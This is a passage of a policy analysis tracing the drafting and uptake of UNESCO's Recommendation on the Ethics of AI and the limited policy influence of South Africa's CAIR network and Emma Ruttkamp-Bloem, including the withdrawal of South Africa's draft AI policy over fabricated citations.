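| June 2021 | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies | Thrives when all its parts can thrive | Care for others and for nature |
| November 2021 | Same as June | Same as June | Same as June |

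The experts expanded the passage themselves in September, extending the idea of connection from humans to all living creatures and adding an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity" between people. The biggest changes came between September and June, when references to human rights, justice and "autonomous decision-making" replaced all mention of "harmony" and a warning about harm to "humankind as a collective". The General Conference then changed only a few commas.

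The clause about the greater whole changed most in meaning. In 2020 it read "which is diminished when others are diminished in any way", meaning that harm to one person is a loss to everyone. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, had described ubuntu in almost the same words in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999). In the adopted wording, the whole "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive". An individualist could accept that too, since it may mean only that a society does well when each member has a fair chance.

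Even so, when the United Kingdom asked during the negotiations for the source of the paragraph, UNESCO's rapporteur recorded that the Ubuntu philosophy had inspired it, citing the African scholars Moeketsi Letseka, John Mbiti and Mogobe Ramose. The rapporteur did not mention Buddhism or Taoism, so the evidence for the Eastern influence is mainly Ruttkamp-Bloem's own account.

Ruttkamp-Bloem has called the result a solid compromise, but she also thinks a fair amount of cultural content was lost. The comparison supports both points. The passage kept the idea that people are bound together and the bond of solidarity, but lost the language that set it apart from a standard statement on human rights. She seems able to work with the new wording, since in her 2023 slides she used the clause about thriving to explain the "mutual human bondedness" that she finds in Ubuntu, Mahayana Buddhism and Daoism.

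### The readiness and impact assessments

The Recommendation commits UNESCO to developing two tools, one for assessing a country and one for assessing an AI system. In a flyer, UNESCO said that nobody could write rules for every aspect of AI without stifling innovation, and presented the tools as a way to deal with this problem.

The readiness assessment examines whether a country has the laws, skills and infrastructure to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO's manual for it, *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), covers five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological. Local researchers or consultants usually collect the evidence with help from ministries and other groups, and write a report with recommendations. In Chile, the first country to finish, UNESCO hired a consulting firm that completed the work in under a year, according to Indice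 Latam, the website of a Latin American AI index.

The ethical impact assessment covers a particular system. For example, a city might want software that ranks applicants for public housing. Before buying it, officials would ask who might lose out, whether the training data reflects past discrimination, and how an applicant could challenge the ranking. They would also consult people on the waiting list. The assessment should cover human rights, labour rights and the environment, and officials should repeat it as the system changes. A readiness assessment would cover the country more generally, including whether it has a data protection law and staff who can carry out such checks.

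In the negotiations, Russia argued that both tools should be available only on request and that it was not UNESCO's job to evaluate states. Other states replied that they had already limited UNESCO's help to "interested Member States", a phrase that was not in the September draft. A country can therefore avoid an assessment by not asking for one.

Public figures on UNESCO's readiness assessment often count the countries that have started it rather than those that have finished. IT Edge News' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* (2023) listed 50 countries as taking part that year. By 2026, at least six countries had published or presented reports: Chile, Kenya, South Africa, Namibia, India and El Salvador. The real total is higher, since others had also finished or were close to finishing. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India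 AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the release of India's report at a summit in New Delhi, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* covers the Salvadoran report. Kazakhstan did not begin its assessment until May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative*.

South Africa completed its assessment by early 2025, but CAIR did not lead it. UNESCO appointed the African Observatory on Responsible AI, a project of a separate South African research organisation, to run the assessments in nine countries of southern and eastern Africa. The *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the Global Center on AI Governance, the observatory's parent body, reported that four of the nine assessments were complete and that South Africa's and Kenya's were already public.

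There is little independent evidence about what the assessments achieve. The UNESCO official who led the work wrote in the Mail & Guardian that the Recommendation was guiding national strategies in more than 70 countries, but she was describing her own programme, and "guiding" could mean anything from a citation to a new law. CIPIT's *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an analysis from a Kenyan university centre, treats Namibia's report as the foundation for a future national strategy. This suggests that a government may use the report in planning, but it is not evidence that AI systems in Namibia have become safer or fairer.

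In *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing laws and policies in twelve African countries and warned that governments were adopting AI frameworks without checking whether they suited local conditions. They suggested learning from rules that already work in other sectors, such as banking. A readiness assessment could help with this if it looks closely at local institutions. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare countries that completed one with similar countries that did not. Even then, the countries that volunteer may already be the most interested in regulating AI.

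Governments can also choose an assessment from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 assessments that UNDP completed between 2024 and 2026. Two United Nations bodies are therefore asking governments similar questions, which may strain small ministries.

### Criticisms and replies

The most common criticism of the Recommendation is that it has no force. Defenders reply that governments would not have agreed to a binding text of this scope, and that a shared standard is better than none. This is a reasonable argument for adopting the text but a weaker one for relying on it, because the ban on mass surveillance matters most in countries whose governments are least likely to follow voluntary advice.

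Critics also find the text vague. Yilma, for example, complains that the passage on interconnectedness gives developers no guidance. Singapore raised a more practical concern during the negotiations, about the sentence saying that where AI seriously threatens human rights, transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets". The text does not specify who should receive them, and Singapore warned that such a general requirement could endanger privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. Other states considered the sentence important and kept it. A defender could reply that 193 countries with different legal systems need room to fill in the details, and that officials should do so in the impact assessment. That makes the quality of the assessments more important, but no outside body is required to check them.

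Some states objected that the text went too far or settled a question too early. Delegates strongly supported a provision against giving AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property or be sued, because they wanted humans to remain responsible. But Japan commented that there was no international consensus on the question and that it might matter in future.

Iran argued that sanctions hold back AI development in some poorer countries, and it wanted the text to mention "unilateral coercive measures", a term for sanctions that one state imposes on another. A few states agreed, but most replied that sanctions were outside UNESCO's mandate. As a compromise, delegates added the words "including through multilateralism" to a paragraph on global cooperation in the preamble.

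## The group's part in African and South African policy

Ruttkamp-Bloem has held several advisory posts on AI in Africa and at the United Nations. There is much less evidence that African policymakers have taken up her proposals, or that CAIR as an institution has had any part in their decisions.

Some kinds of evidence that the group influenced policy would be stronger than others. A seat on an official body shows that someone from the group had access to decision-makers, who may have ignored the advice. If a policy cites the group, its drafters at least knew of the work. A provision that matches one of the group's proposals is stronger evidence, as long as the drafters had no other obvious source for the idea.

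### Advisory posts in Africa

By 2022 Ruttkamp-Bloem held two African advisory posts, according to her World Science Forum speaker biography, *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*. She was on a consultative roundtable on ethics at the African Union Development Agency, which runs development programmes for the continent's governments. She was also on a task team of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors how states apply the African Charter, the continent's main human rights treaty. Speakers often supply such biographies themselves, but there is no particular reason to doubt these entries.

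Ruttkamp-Bloem's seat on the roundtable is weak evidence of influence. It does not show that the agency acted on her advice, or that she worked on the AI report that the agency and an African Union panel on emerging technologies published in 2021. That report covered jobs in industries such as farming and mining, as well as skills, infrastructure and regulation.

In 2021 the Commission adopted Resolution 473, on AI, robotics and other new technologies. It called on states to make these technologies compatible with the rights in the African Charter and to keep AI under human control, which it wanted codified as a human rights principle. The Commission also promised a study to develop standards, and the task team worked on it.

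Ruttkamp-Bloem's place on the team is therefore no evidence that she influenced the resolution, including the reference to Ubuntu that Yilma criticises. She had an opportunity to influence the study, but ideas it shares with her work could have come from elsewhere. For example, the African Charter lists duties that individuals owe to their families and society, so an emphasis on duties in the study would match her views but might come from the Charter. A proposal to revise standards as a country's AI readiness changes, or an analysis of AI's harms as epistemic injustice, would be clearer evidence of her influence.

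### The African Union's AI strategy

Influence is easier to look for in a published text. African ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024 as a plan for 2025 to 2030. It depends on member states to write national strategies in line with it.

CAIR's name appears in the adopted strategy only in the list of abbreviations. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from May 2024, has the same entry in its list. The drafters may have cut a passage about research institutes and forgotten to update the list, since the African Masters in Machine Intelligence, a training programme, is also on the adopted strategy's list but missing from its text. The entry suggests that someone involved had heard of CAIR, but it doesn't show whether they used its work.

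UNESCO's Recommendation is much more prominent. Both versions describe it, in nearly the same words, as the first universal framework of its kind, with ten principles and six areas of policy action. The adopted Recommendation has eleven policy areas and no principle called "social benefit", which both versions list. The drafters probably worked from a summary. They also call the Recommendation a "global regulatory framework", which is too strong for a voluntary text.

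The strategy recommends UNESCO's readiness assessments to help countries write their own strategies, and it names UNESCO's ethical impact assessment as an example of best practice. UNESCO gave technical and financial support for the drafting, and several of its staff are among the named contributors. The link between the Recommendation and the strategy is therefore well documented. Ruttkamp-Bloem is not a named contributor, so her part in the strategy was indirect, through her work chairing the drafting of the Recommendation.

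Several provisions do resemble proposals in her 2023 chapter. In each case, however, the strategy itself contains signs of another possible source.

| Ruttkamp-Bloem's proposal | Similar provision in the strategy | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that people keep revising | Flexible model laws that states can adapt | The African Development Bank, which recommended "adaptive" regulation in 2018 |
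| Assessments of readiness and impact | Both kinds of assessment | UNESCO, which developed the tools |
| Ethics that fits African communities | Ethical guidelines adapted to Africa | Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term plan, which includes shared values and ethics |
| A full part for Africans in global debates | Training for diplomats and common positions before major meetings | African ministers, who asked for work on a common position on AI in 2019 |

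The match on revising rules is also incomplete. The drafters want regulation to be "agile", a common term in technology policy, but they do not say who should revise a country's rules or when, and neither does Ruttkamp-Bloem. If the Union had adopted a detailed procedure of hers, it would be easier to recognise as her work.

The strategy's description of Ubuntu differs from Ruttkamp-Bloem's chapter. The strategy calls it a value that "respects collective community over individuality", but Gyekye, whom she discusses most, ranks neither above the other. The drafters would probably have worded this more carefully if they had used her chapter closely.

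Some of the wording also moved away from her concerns between May and July. The draft's summary listed racial stereotypes among the risks of generative AI, and ethnic minorities among the groups AI might discriminate against. The corresponding sentences in the adopted summary mention neither. Stereotyping is a central example of what she, following Crawford, calls representational harm. The adopted strategy does warn about harmful stereotypes in its chapter on safety.

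The African Observatory on Responsible AI, which ran UNESCO's readiness assessments in southern and eastern Africa, has a clearer place in the plan than CAIR. The drafters name it as a body that should help put the strategy into practice. Rachel Adams, who heads its parent organisation, is a named contributor. CAIR may still gain a role, because the drafters asked the African Union Commission to make an inventory of the continent's AI research centres and help them work together.

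### The United Nations advisory body

Ruttkamp-Bloem also served on the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN Secretary-General set up in 2023 to propose international arrangements for governing AI. Members served in a personal capacity, so she did not represent South Africa or CAIR. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists her only as a professor at the University of Pretoria.

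The UN body had 39 members, including executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. At least two others had links to the Recommendation. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist, had been on the Ad Hoc Expert Group, and Virginia Dignum of Umeå University belonged to UNESCO's group on implementing it. Any idea that the body took from the Recommendation could have come through them.

In its final report, published in September 2024, the body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The UN General Assembly agreed to create both in August 2025. The body therefore affected international policy, but it had so many members that this is poor evidence of what any one of them contributed.

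### The withdrawn national policy

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public until 10 June to comment. Cabinet had approved publication after meetings on 25 March and 1 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The draft added to an earlier policy framework the principle of intergenerational equity, which holds that AI should serve the well-being of future generations as well as present ones. This principle is an old one in environmental law, so its inclusion is not evidence that CAIR's ethics group influenced the draft.

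Two weeks later, the news outlet News24 reported that several academic journals cited in the draft did not exist. Someone had used generative AI in the drafting, and about six of the 67 references were made up, an error known as hallucination. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the policy on 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility.

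The department suspended two officials while it investigated. Cabinet did not approve the withdrawal until June, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported, and the official notice was dated 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). By then the original deadline for comments had passed.

It is unclear whether CAIR or any of its members commented on the draft. They had only 16 days before Malatsi withdrew it, and organisations often send their comments close to the deadline. If CAIR did not comment, that would therefore be weak evidence that it lacked interest in the policy.

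### The review panel

Malatsi appointed seven experts to review the policy and announced their names in Parliament on 12 May. The chair is Benjamin Rosman, a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand. Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel* identifies him as director of its MIND Institute. As ITWeb reported, the other members are:

- Vukosi Marivate, a professor at the University of Pretoria
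- Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation
- Jabu Mtsweni of the CSIR
- Lufuno Tshikalange, an advocate
- Heather Irvine
- Tshepo Feela

The announcement does not list CAIR as anyone's affiliation. Rosman's university does not belong to the CAIR network. Marivate and Mtsweni work for the University of Pretoria and the CSIR, which have close ties to the network, but working there does not make someone a member, and neither man's appointment gives CAIR a seat.

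The ministry described the panel's expertise as AI research, law and governance. It did not mention ethics, although Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the Presidency, said in June that the revised policy should set national standards for the ethical use of AI. Lawyers and governance specialists may know ethics well, but Ruttkamp-Bloem would have been an obvious candidate if the panel had included a place for a philosopher.

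The panel also has limited power. According to ITWeb, Jeanette Morwane, a senior official in the department, told members of Parliament that the panel would advise the minister and a team in the department would do the redrafting. Even a CAIR member on the panel would have had to persuade the minister and then rely on officials to include the advice in the text.

### Delays to the redraft

In May the department planned to send a revised policy to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. By September, Malatsi was giving March as the date for a new draft (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*). In October the redrafting team was working towards a deadline of 30 November, with the policy due before Cabinet by March 2027 (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The text will stay unpublished until Cabinet approves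 it for comment (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*).

The department had also hoped to finish the policy in the 2026/27 financial year, which ends in March. That now looks almost impossible, because the public still has to comment after Cabinet has approved the draft.

Members of Parliament have had trouble getting information about the work. In November officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new policy, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which would be one way to make parts of the Recommendation binding in South Africa.

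The delays complicate Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument that ethics can respond to AI faster than law. The draft was a policy rather than a statute, and one of its purposes was to set ethical standards, yet at least ten months will pass between its withdrawal and the publication of a replacement. Government guidance on ethics goes through many of the same offices as legislation and can be just as slow.

### The science department and the Academy's forum

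CAIR's people are easier to find in bodies close to the science department. The Academy of Science of South Africa, the country's official science academy, advises the government and receives public money through the department. The steering committee of its AI Forum includes Meyer, CAIR's co-director, and Ruttkamp-Bloem. This forum is separate from the Forum for Artificial Intelligence Research, the conference that CAIR hosted in 2019.

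The steering committee is the clearest example of CAIR's leaders taking part in a national discussion of AI. It is evidence only of access, not of influence on policy, because the communications department has no duty to follow any advice the Academy publishes.

The science department's own strategic work on AI is the framework from its minister's advisory council. The framework covers the research system that CAIR belongs to, so the network has an interest in it, but this does not show that CAIR's members helped to write it.

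### How far the split between departments explains CAIR's position

CAIR is distant from the national policy, possibly because its main funder does not write it. This is an inference from how responsibilities are divided and who has been appointed. The communications department chooses its own advisers, so CAIR has no obvious formal channel into the drafting.

The split explains less about who sits on the review panel. The communications minister seems to have been willing to use people from the science department's side, since he chose Mtsweni, whose employer runs the research platform that supports CAIR. Personal choice may have mattered more. In MyBroadband's *Dream team to fix AI policy blunder in South Africa*, Rosman said that Malatsi had picked the members and contacted them himself. The panel also had only seven places, so the minister had to leave out most of the country's AI specialists.

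A change of approach in July may provide a better test. *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the government now intends to issue general guidelines and let individual sectors write their own AI strategies. The science department would presumably lead any strategy for research, and CAIR would be a natural source of advice. If the science department consulted CAIR while the communications department continued to work without it, the split between the two departments would look like a good explanation. If the science department also left CAIR out, the cause would probably be something else, perhaps that the network does little to seek a role in policy.
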